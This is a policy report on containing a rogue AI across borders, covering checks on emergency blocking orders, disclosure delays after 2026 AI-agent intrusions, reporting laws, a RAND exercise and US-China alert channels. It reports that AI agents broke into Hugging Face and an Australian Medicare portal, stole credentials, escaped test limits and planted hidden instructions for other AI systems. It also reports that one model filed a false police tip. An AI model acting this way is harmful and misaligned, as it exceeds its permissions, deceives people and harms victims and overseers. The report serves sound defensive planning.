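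On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders while performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data but did not rule out submitting forms, according to Anthropic's report, as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* says the model left the name and contact fields blank.

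The police system marked the model's false tip as spam, so no investigator saw it. The tip's vague wording reads more like filler text than a plan. Anthropic, which was running the model, did not discover the incident until 28 September, 72 days after it happened, and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

Neither agent impersonated an official or persuaded an institution to act, so these cases are weaker evidence than the human forgeries. But the stalker fooled Verizon with a poor forgery, and a current model could easily write a better one. Agents could also supply witnesses to support a forged order. In AISI's tests, one agent left public instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. AISI says that agents also planted hidden instructions where they expected other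 people's AI systems to read them. A company that let an AI assistant sort incoming emergency orders would have to protect it against hidden instructions in those orders.

### Five ways to check an order

The times below are rough estimates for a company with staff on duty and all the preparation done. The last column assumes that an intruder controls the sender's computers as well as its email.

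| Check | Minutes added | Preparation | If an intruder controls the sender's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed message | 1–2 | Exchange keys and replace them regularly | Fails if the signing key is on those systems |
| Call to a known number | 5–15 | Keep a list of numbers up to date | May fail if the phones use the same network |
| Approval by two people | 5–20 | Have a second person on call | Fails if both rely on the same message |
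| Vouching by a trust community | 10–60 | Years of contact | Works if members know of the incident from elsewhere |
| Line independent of the internet | 1–5 | Install and staff dedicated equipment | Works if the intruder cannot reach the equipment |

A digital signature is the fastest check. The sender signs with a secret key, and the recipient's software uses a matching public key to confirm who signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. The recipient needs the public key before the emergency, because an impostor could send a false key with a false order. In 2021, US senators introduced a bill to require digital signatures on certain court orders, including those for seizing domain names, but Congress did not pass it.

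Signatures would have exposed most of the forged data requests, since the criminals who had hijacked email accounts would also have needed the officers' keys. An intruder who had the key could do more harm, because recipients would completely trust a signed order. Keeping the key on a separate device that works only when a person presses a button makes theft much harder, but an intruder could still change the list of addresses on the official's computer before the official signs it.

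If an order may have come from a hijacked email account, the recipient can check it by calling the sender on a number they already have. An incoming call that shows a genuine number proves little. The group that deceived Charter faked the police department's number. It also had a recording of an Amazon employee phoning to confirm a request, which suggests that the call reached the impostors. Amazon says it noticed irregularities and blocked them. The recipient should ask whether the order is genuine and read out the addresses, in case the list changed on the way. If the sender's phones run over its office network, the recipient should call a mobile phone or another agency in the same country.

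Requiring two people to approve an order protects against a mistake by one tired or frightened employee. However, two people reading the same forged document can make the same mistake, so the second should check the order with a different source, such as the recipient's own national response team. At night the second person may be asleep, and most of the delay would come from waking them.

A trust community is useful when there is no key or phone number for checking an order. Estonia's response team got foreign networks to block attackers in 2007 because visiting engineers vouched for its head. Strict admission rules make it hard for an invented person to join, but someone who hijacked a member's account would benefit from that member's reputation. Members would therefore have to say how they know the order is genuine. A member who has just spoken to the sender has good evidence, but one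 who has only known her for years can't tell who is using her account today.

Another method, used by several companies, is to register officials before they can send requests. But Google confirmed in September 2025 that someone had created a fraudulent account in its portal for police requests (Paganini, 2025, *Cybercrime group accessed Google Law Enforcement Request System (LERS)*). Google disabled the account and said nobody had sent a request from it. Kodex also rates officials by their history of valid requests, but this would not help a national team sending its first containment order.

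The last method avoids the internet altogether. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, designed CATALINK as a secure way for leaders of nuclear-armed states to exchange short messages when other networks have failed. Its design is meant to be open, so that rival governments can inspect it for hidden weaknesses. This would hold up best against an intruder in the sender's office network, and it would still work if containment measures had cut off ordinary communications. (The operators' INOC-DBA hotline would not, because its calls travel over the internet.)

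No government is publicly known to have put CATALINK into service. It would also connect leaders, not the engineers who run routers. A message could get from Washington to Beijing in a minute, but Chinese officials would then need a trustworthy way to pass it to a carrier, and each further step would need its own check.

All five methods can confirm who sent an order, but not whether the order is correct or whether a genuine sender has a hostile motive. Recipients can partly check the content by comparing the listed addresses with their own traffic records and with a list of hospitals, emergency services and response teams that they will not block without separate confirmation.

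A recipient could check an order carefully in about half an hour, allowing for a signature check, a ten-minute call and fifteen minutes to find a second approver. In that time, the number of copies of a rogue AI would grow by 41% if it doubled every hour, or by 0.7% if it doubled every two days. The delay becomes serious when an order passes through a chain of organisations. If six organisations each took half an hour, one after another, the checks would take three hours, and the number of copies would grow eightfold in the fast case. Sending the order to all six at once would keep the delay to half an hour.

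### A genuine order ignored as fake

Strict checking can also harm people by delaying genuine requests. In June 2007 a man abducted 18-year-old Kelsey Smith from a shop car park in Kansas. Verizon took about four days to give police the location of her phone, and searchers found her body within an hour of receiving it. Her killer had probably murdered her on the first day, so a faster answer might not have saved her. Suspicion of forgery did not cause Verizon's delay. Kansas and many other states later passed laws that require carriers to provide locations in emergencies. These laws speed up genuine requests but leave employees less freedom to delay doubtful ones.

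Companies that impostors have fooled may now reject a genuine order. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) counts nearly 61,000 complaints between January 2025 and July 2026, and lists an urgent tone among the scammers' methods. A real official warning of a rogue AI would sound urgent too. It might also never reach a person. Philadelphia's police did not explain why their system marked the false tip as spam, and the same filter might discard a true one.

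Calling the sender back reduces the risk of obeying a forged order or ignoring a genuine one, because the real sender can say whether they issued it. The FBI advises people to use official public contact details, not those the caller supplies, according to Markovic (2026), in *Scammers impersonate cops, use arrest threats to extort victims*. But public numbers may lead only to a switchboard that closes at night, so response teams would need to give carriers a number that someone always answers.

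Carriers should also decide in advance what to do if nobody answers the phone. For example, a carrier could block the listed addresses that its own records show attacking other machines for an hour, and keep phoning about the rest. A forger would gain little from this, since the blocked machines would already be attacking others. But copies of a rogue AI that were running quietly would not show up in those records as attackers, so they would stay online until somebody answered.

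## How soon do other countries learn of an AI incident?

In 2026 AI agents broke into other organisations' computers several times during tests. Where the dates are public, the developers took between nine days and about four months to tell the victims. As far as is publicly known, most governments learned of these break-ins at the same time as the public, from an announcement or a news report.

| Incident (2026) | Break-in | First noticed by | Link to the developer's AI | Notice to victim | Notice to a government |
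|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 20 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face to law enforcement |
| OpenAI agent at Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September (the victim was a government agency) |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | Anthropic, 23 July | 24 July | 27 July, to two of the three | Anthropic mentions none |
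| Google's Gemini at three companies | May | A contractor, which told Google in late July | Late July | Given, without a date | Given, without a date |

### Hugging Face found the attack before OpenAI did

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, attributed an intrusion detected earlier that week to an autonomous AI agent system. The company had also reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but did not know whose system it was. Governments could therefore read about the attack five days after it began, but would not have known which company could switch the model off.

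OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how the two companies traced the intrusion to OpenAI's tests. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems, and about five and a half hours later staff began stopping the tests responsible. The next day they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, and that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its own investigation. Once the companies compared evidence, they established the link in less than a day. OpenAI (2026) made the link public on 21 July.

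Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports a delay of roughly ten days. OpenAI's dates give a delay of nine days from the first theft of credentials on 11 July.

OpenAI concedes that some of the signals it saw could have triggered an earlier response. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents probing the research network, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that an intruder had taken administrator control of a server that supplied software to the agents. They rebuilt the server, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

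Outsiders have checked only part of this history. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike to validate its main findings. It also commissioned a study from two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, but limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The earlier alerts and the notice to Hugging Face fall outside that period.

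Shutting the models down took longer than tracing them. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work with the family of research models involved. But on 29 July, ten days after the alert, they found one more version still in use, even though a single company controlled all the computers.

### Eighty-four days to reach Canberra, and nine more inside it

In June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health insurance system. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records.

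OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August, when it was searching the logs of past tests after the Hugging Face attack. It wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the last four weeks of the delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

The rest of the delay was Australian. Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, let Information Age reconstruct it in Australian Eastern time:

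1. At 02:42 on Thursday 10 September OpenAI's email reached a mailbox where the public can send security tips.
2. At 14:12 on Friday, almost 36 hours later, staff read it during a daily check.
3. On Monday they began testing whether the flaw was real, and on Tuesday they confirmed it.
4. At 17:26 on Tuesday they informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber defence agency. At 18:00 they took the portal offline.
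5. On Saturday 19 September the news reached the prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute.
6. On 24 September Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public.

Officials had rated the incident "low" in impact, which explains some of the delay. But the body set up to understand AI risks heard nothing for nine days, and it was a minister's adviser who asked whether anyone had contacted it. The Signals Directorate's first call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco was scheduled for 22 September, twelve days after the email. A phone call to the Signals Directorate on the first morning might have avoided much of the delay.

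Governments that are victims of an AI incident can delay a warning just as companies can. On 18 September, Services Australia's security chief, Garrett McDonald, wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. That is a normal precaution while engineers are still checking a system, but it meant other countries with similar portals had no reason to check their own logs.

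The first public account was also incomplete. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agent's dealings with three other government websites, including the health institute's, appeared entirely normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The later chronology includes the failed attempt to access the institute's non-public data. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It also set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026).

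### One contractor's mistake and several disclosures

Anthropic's and Google's incidents both came from tests by Irregular, a company that several developers pay to test their models' hacking skills. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and had found all three break-ins by 24 July. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to reach the victims, but it had not reached one of them by 30 July, when it published its account. The other two had not noticed the break-ins.

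Anthropic sent notice three days after discovery, which is quick, although OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day it found the link. But Anthropic's earliest break-in was in April, at least 88 days before it sent any notice. Anthropic did not name the organisations or their countries, so a foreign government reading its account could not tell whether any of its own companies were among them.

Irregular told the other developers in late July. Google said nothing publicly until 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report and 50 days after Anthropic's public account. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* quotes Google's vice-president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, as saying that the company had made sure the three victims knew. A spokesperson said Google had notified authorities, without giving a date or saying which ones. According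 to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google thought a public announcement unnecessary because its safety checks had worked as intended. Adkins told Reuters that Gemini had stopped in all three cases. That is a fair reason to call the damage small, but the same faulty tests had affected at least three other developers, and an earlier announcement would have helped outsiders see how common the problem was.

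### What the reporting laws require

Laws in the EU, California and New York require the developers of the most capable models to report incidents. Each law has its own definition of an incident and its own reporting deadline.

| Law | First report due | Recipient | Duty to warn foreign victims or governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None outside the EU |
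| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | None |

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the largest ones, must report serious incidents "without undue delay". These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines, counted from when a company learns that its model was involved. Companies have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure,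 five for a serious cybersecurity breach (such as a model copying its own weights out), ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

An American developer that sells its model in Europe must therefore report an incident to the EU's AI Office. This is the closest thing to a duty to inform a foreign government, and one report could reach all 27 member countries. The AI Office may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement protects it, but it does not have to. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI describes the model that led the Hugging Face attack as an internal prototype that it never intended to release, so the duty may not cover that model. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that played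 a smaller part in the attack, is harder to exclude.

California's law, in force since January 2026, makes no exception for unreleased models, but its list of "critical safety incidents" is short. It covers a loss of control, or a theft of model weights, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage; and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Only the last could plausibly apply to any of the four incidents in the table, and OpenAI's lawyers could still be disputing whether it applies after the 15-day reporting deadline. Reports are exempt from public-records requests, but the state may pass them to the federal government. New York's amended act follows California's closely but shortens the deadline to 72 hours.

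Australia and Britain have no comparable duty for AI developers. Australia requires operators of critical infrastructure to report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours and others within 72, and a British bill introduced in November 2025 sets limits of 24 and 72 hours for essential services and some of their suppliers. The EU's NIS2 directive works the same way. These rules apply to the organisation under attack, so the time limits don't start until it notices the attack. Neither Services Australia nor the two organisations that Anthropic reached had done so.

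Australia's position may change soon. The government set up a taskforce to decide whether its procedures suit AI incidents and whether OpenAI broke the law, and the government expects to legislate on AI safety in 2027. At a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, supported mandatory reporting and said the company had learnt "that it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

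Singapore's national security minister, K. Shanmugam, said on 13 October that Singapore and other countries had made a stronger request, asking the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. Two days later OpenAI promised to alert affected agencies in Singapore once it was confident that an incident had occurred, but it would not commit to a deadline (The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that some governments want a deep analysis first and others want to know at once. A company cannot satisfy both with one message, but it could send an early alert and then a fuller analysis. OpenAI's promise also lets the company decide when it is "confident" enough to send an alert, and in the Medicare case it took four weeks to become confident.

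### The clocks against the measured delays

Suppose that all three laws had covered the Medicare break-in and that their reporting periods had started on 12 August. New York would have received a report by 15 August, 58 days after the break-in. The EU would have received one by 17 August (day 60) under the code's five-day limit, and California by 27 August (day 70). All three would have been sooner than 84 days, but the Australian government would have received a report only if one of these regulators had chosen to pass it on. The incident channel between the United States and China would not have helped, because Australia is not part of it.

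Most of the delay came before the companies discovered the incidents, which is when reporting deadlines would have started. OpenAI took up to 55 of the 84 days to find the break-in, and Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest one and three days to report it. A law requiring notice within an hour of discovery would have made little difference to Anthropic's victims. Requiring developers to monitor their tests as they run would have helped the victims more, and Anthropic says that real-time monitoring would have revealed the problem sooner.

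The legal deadlines for reporting are also long compared with how fast a program could copy itself. If the number of copies doubled every two days, it would grow nearly threefold in New York's 72 hours, almost sixfold in five days and about 180-fold in California's fifteen days. Doubling every hour would mean sixteen-million-fold growth within California's 24-hour limit, so the program would run out of machines first. These laws suit regulators who want to learn from incidents, but to contain the program, a government would need to hear within the first hour or two from someone who could supply a list of addresses and accounts.

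### Would a large attack show itself sooner?

These delays may not show how quickly countries would learn of a real emergency. All four incidents came out of tests, did limited damage and gave their victims little reason to investigate. Kwon called the Australian breaches "not super sophisticated", and Marles called their impact relatively minor. The effects of a large attack would be obvious, as they were in 2003 when the Slammer worm filled network links within minutes. On this view, once banks and airports had started to fail, other countries would know something was wrong without an email from the developer.

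The Hugging Face case partly supports this. It was the most damaging of the four incidents and the only one that the victim noticed by itself and made public within days. Developers were also barely looking for incidents before July. OpenAI began reviewing old tests only after that attack, and later extended the review back to November 2025. In September its staff stopped a stray training run within hours.

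But Hugging Face also shows the limits of this argument. Its engineers knew that an AI agent had attacked them but not whose it was, and the company that could have told them was asking whether its own data was safe. Governments might learn even less from failures at banks and airports, because ordinary faults cause them too. Visible damage shows that something is wrong, but responders also need to know which model is running, on whose accounts, and with which stolen passwords. The developer is likely to have that information first.

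A program that spreads quietly before it does any harm would also give no early sign of this kind. Its copies are fewest during that period, and suspending a few accounts might be enough to stop it. In the Anthropic and Medicare cases, the intruders did nothing conspicuous and the victims learned of the intrusion only from the developer, so these cases are better evidence for this stage than for the one after harm begins.

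## Would rival governments cooperate or suspect a disguised attack?

The company that built a rogue AI may be able to list the machines it is running on, but some of those machines could be in a rival country. If Washington sent Beijing a list of 400 addresses in China and asked it to block them, Chinese officials might distrust the list even if they were certain that the US government had sent it. The addresses might belong to systems that American spies want offline, or the program might be an American weapon whose makers now deny controlling it. American officials would have the same doubts if AI agents attacked them from Chinese servers and Beijing said that nobody was in control.

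### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, which rehearses the American side of this problem. RAND ran it four times over two months from spring 2025. The exercise takes two hours, needs no preparation and suits 10 to 16 players. Players acted as the National Security Council's principals, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

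In the first turn, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks arrive from around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible, but the players must recommend a response. In the second turn, set one week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents caused the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and started taking over factories. They have no known motives and do not communicate.

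In all four runs, the players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's place in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to stop Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents from spreading | Necessary partner |

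The players thought the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking Chinese officials to help it lock down infected networks. Wrongly blaming China would also be hard to undo, because Beijing would remember the mobilisation when the request for help arrived. But if the United States waited a week to be certain and the AI's copies doubled every two days, there would be about eleven times as many by then.

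Not knowing whether further attacks were coming also made the players more aggressive, and they leaned towards preventive action even if it was disruptive. They looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, and suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

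In the second turn, all four groups called international cooperation vital, including cooperation with China. They wanted a back channel to Beijing on rogue AI that both sides had used before any crisis. They also wanted ways to deter hostile governments from exploiting the emergency, so Beijing would receive threats and requests for help from the same government at about the same time. Their ideas for attacking the agents included electromagnetic pulse weapons, although Vermeer, one of the report's co-authors, has warned that other nuclear powers could mistake such explosions for a first strike.

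The evidence is limited. Analysts filled 33 of the 50 places across the four runs, while current or former principals filled seven, and one run had no principals. The organisers adjusted the scenario slightly between runs, and RAND analysts decided from written notes which issues had mattered most. All the participants played American officials, so none represented China.

In the second turn of the exercise, the players also learned who was responsible. A real president would have only a probability to go on, and China's leaders would have to decide whether to believe the American account. The four runs suggest American officials would want Chinese help against a rogue AI, but provide no evidence about whether China would give it.

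### How much trust would a request need?

A calculation shows how much a government would have to trust a request before it made sense to comply. The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate any real government's views. Let *p* be the probability the recipient assigns to the request being honest. Let *C* be the harm the recipient suffers by complying with a deceptive request, and *L* the loss it avoids by complying with an honest one.

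1. A government that complies loses *C* if the request is a trick, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *C*.
2. A government that refuses loses *L* if the request is honest, so its expected loss is *p* × *L*.
3. Complying is therefore better when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *L*).

| Request | *C* | *L* | Lowest *p* that justifies complying |
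|---|---|---|---|
| Block with no end date | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| The same block against a much graver danger | 3 | 9 | 25% |
| One-hour block that works as well | 0.2 | 1 | 17% |
| One-hour block that avoids only a tenth of the loss | 0.2 | 0.1 | 67% |

A block that expires after an hour requires far less trust, because a trick would do little harm. But the 17% figure assumes that a one-hour block is as useful as a permanent one. If the program resumed after the hour, the recipient would avoid much less damage, and the trust required would rise to 67%. The short block is most useful when the recipient spends the hour examining the machines and then decides whether to renew it.

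Evidence can also change *p*. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that an American request is honest. The Americans then send evidence it can check on its own machines, such as a fingerprint of the program's files, and it finds a match. If the government judges that a match is four times as likely with an honest request as with a trick, its estimate rises to 80%, above the 75% threshold. A government that started at only 5% would reach just over 17%, enough for the one-hour block. A rule that lets responders share such evidence quickly is therefore worth about as much as good relations.

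The model treats every request as either honest or a trick, but an honest government can send a mistaken list. It also assumes that complying with an honest request causes no loss, though any block may cut off innocent customers. If the one-hour block causes a loss of 0.2 whether or not the request is honest, the trust needed to justify it rises only from 17% to 20%. If the open-ended block causes a loss of 3 either way and prevents a loss of 1, no amount of trust would justify it.

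The model also covers only a single request. If a hostile state learned that its rival readily granted one-hour blocks, it could keep asking for them, perhaps during a military operation. Officials also do not weigh national losses as neatly as the formula does. An official who switches off Chinese networks at America's request and turns out to have been tricked may lose his job or go to prison, whereas one who refuses an honest request can blame the confusion of the moment.

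### The US–China incident channel in 2026

China and the United States have now agreed to the back channel that RAND's players wanted. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in May 2024, but direct engagement on AI safety then stopped for two years, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

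The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. It would cover AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the American side kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

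On 25 September, during the week of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a deal in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which are nearly identical. The White House wrote that the countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to establish a channel for "SI incidents". China's text, published the next day, kept "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents", though its foreign ministry said that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

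The difference in wording would matter if either side later argued that the agreement covered only very powerful systems. Both texts described an agreement to set up the channel, so neither claimed that it was working. On 3 October, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the notification system as an American proposal.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He hoped that the wider dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about the countries' differences.

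Trump and Xi were supposed to settle the details in Shenzhen, where they met for about an hour on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, but the meeting produced no major breakthrough. Back in Washington the next day, Trump said he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

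Bessent also told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. By the end of November neither government had published rules for the incident channel or said that anyone had used it. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

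### What the two governments have not defined

Neither government has said what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The July break-in at Hugging Face would have met Triolo's threshold if the victim had been Chinese, but probably not Chan's. The lower threshold is better for containment because copies are easiest to stop before they have hurt anyone, but it would also produce many more alerts.

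Neither government has said who would send and receive the alerts. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the two countries' AI safety institutes or at new regulators. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach the two leaders. A channel between finance officials would suit neither case. Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, who have led the talks so far, are senior enough to reach their presidents, but neither runs a team that could read a list of network addresses at any hour.

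Neither the United States nor China has published a time limit for sending an alert or answering one. Triolo pointed out that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents. China already requires network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours. In the United States, individual states set the reporting laws for AI developers, so a report might reach an office in California before it reaches anyone in Washington who could alert Beijing.

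Even a channel with all three would only carry warnings. Neither government's text obliges the recipient to block an address, preserve evidence or explain a refusal. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway" if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure (quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

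### The record of earlier lines

The line between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, had a comparable purpose. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and US aircraft took off towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet leadership why the aircraft were flying. The Soviet government could check his explanation against what the aircraft then did, which is much harder with a program whose behaviour nobody can predict.

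The record with China is worse. On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed without permission on Hainan Island. The two presidents had had a direct line since 1998, but American officials spent hours trying to reach a senior Chinese official who would talk. Each government blamed the other's pilot. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until the US ambassador delivered a letter saying the US was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing.

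The balloon incident of 2023 resembles the rogue AI problem more closely, because China said the object was out of its control. The Chinese balloon crossed the United States in late January and early February. Beijing called it a civilian research craft blown off course, and Washington called it a surveillance balloon. After an American fighter shot it down on 4 February, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined. China's defence ministry later said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for talks. In June, after the crisis had already damaged relations, the Pentagon concluded that the balloon had not collected intelligence while over the United States.

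In August 2022, China suspended several military dialogues with the United States to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. It also suspended talks on climate change and cooperation against crime. In November 2023, the two governments promised to restore some of the military talks (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). In 2021, Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, said that the few times the United States had used a hotline to China, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

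The 2015 US-China agreement on cybercrime is the closest precedent in subject matter. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity and help mitigate attacks coming from their own territory. They also set up a hotline for requests that got stuck. Officials met several times over the next two years, but the agreement depended on political goodwill, and the talks lapsed after 2017 as relations worsened.

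In one encouraging case, General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, in October 2020, when intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. Milley told him that none was coming. He called again in January 2021, after the riot at the US Capitol. No crisis followed, though nobody can show that the calls prevented one. The two men had dealt with each other before, and neither government had publicly accused the other of planning the attack that China feared.

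The balloon case suggests that China is most likely to stop answering just after a public humiliation. A government that wanted help with a rogue AI would do better to call before making a public accusation. In September 2026, China and the US agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but the Chinese statement gave few details.

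### Reasons for China to cooperate

A program that copies itself between countries would threaten Chinese banks and power stations too, so *L* in the calculation is large for both sides. China's government also takes the danger seriously. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, lists loss of human control among the risks of AI. CNCERT, the national response team that already exchanges warnings with foreign teams, led the drafting. Xi said in the summer of 2026 that AI should be "always under human control" and called for early warning and emergency response systems, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026).

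China could also act quickly once it decided to, because the state owns the carriers that handle most of its international traffic. It has cooperated on a narrow technical request before, when the .cn registry blocked the Conficker worm's domain names, which it could check against the formula the worm used to generate them. A short list of addresses with evidence attached would resemble that request, unlike a request to disconnect a Chinese cloud company.

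Some Chinese scholars are optimistic about cooperation on AI. Fudan University (2026) described its long-term prospects as promising after the May summit. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel reported by VOA that talks could build confidence. He also thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could allow.

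### Chip controls, secrecy and blame

Export controls on AI chips give Beijing a continuing reason to suspect American motives. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Bessent's department was therefore drafting the restrictions while he negotiated the alert channel. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

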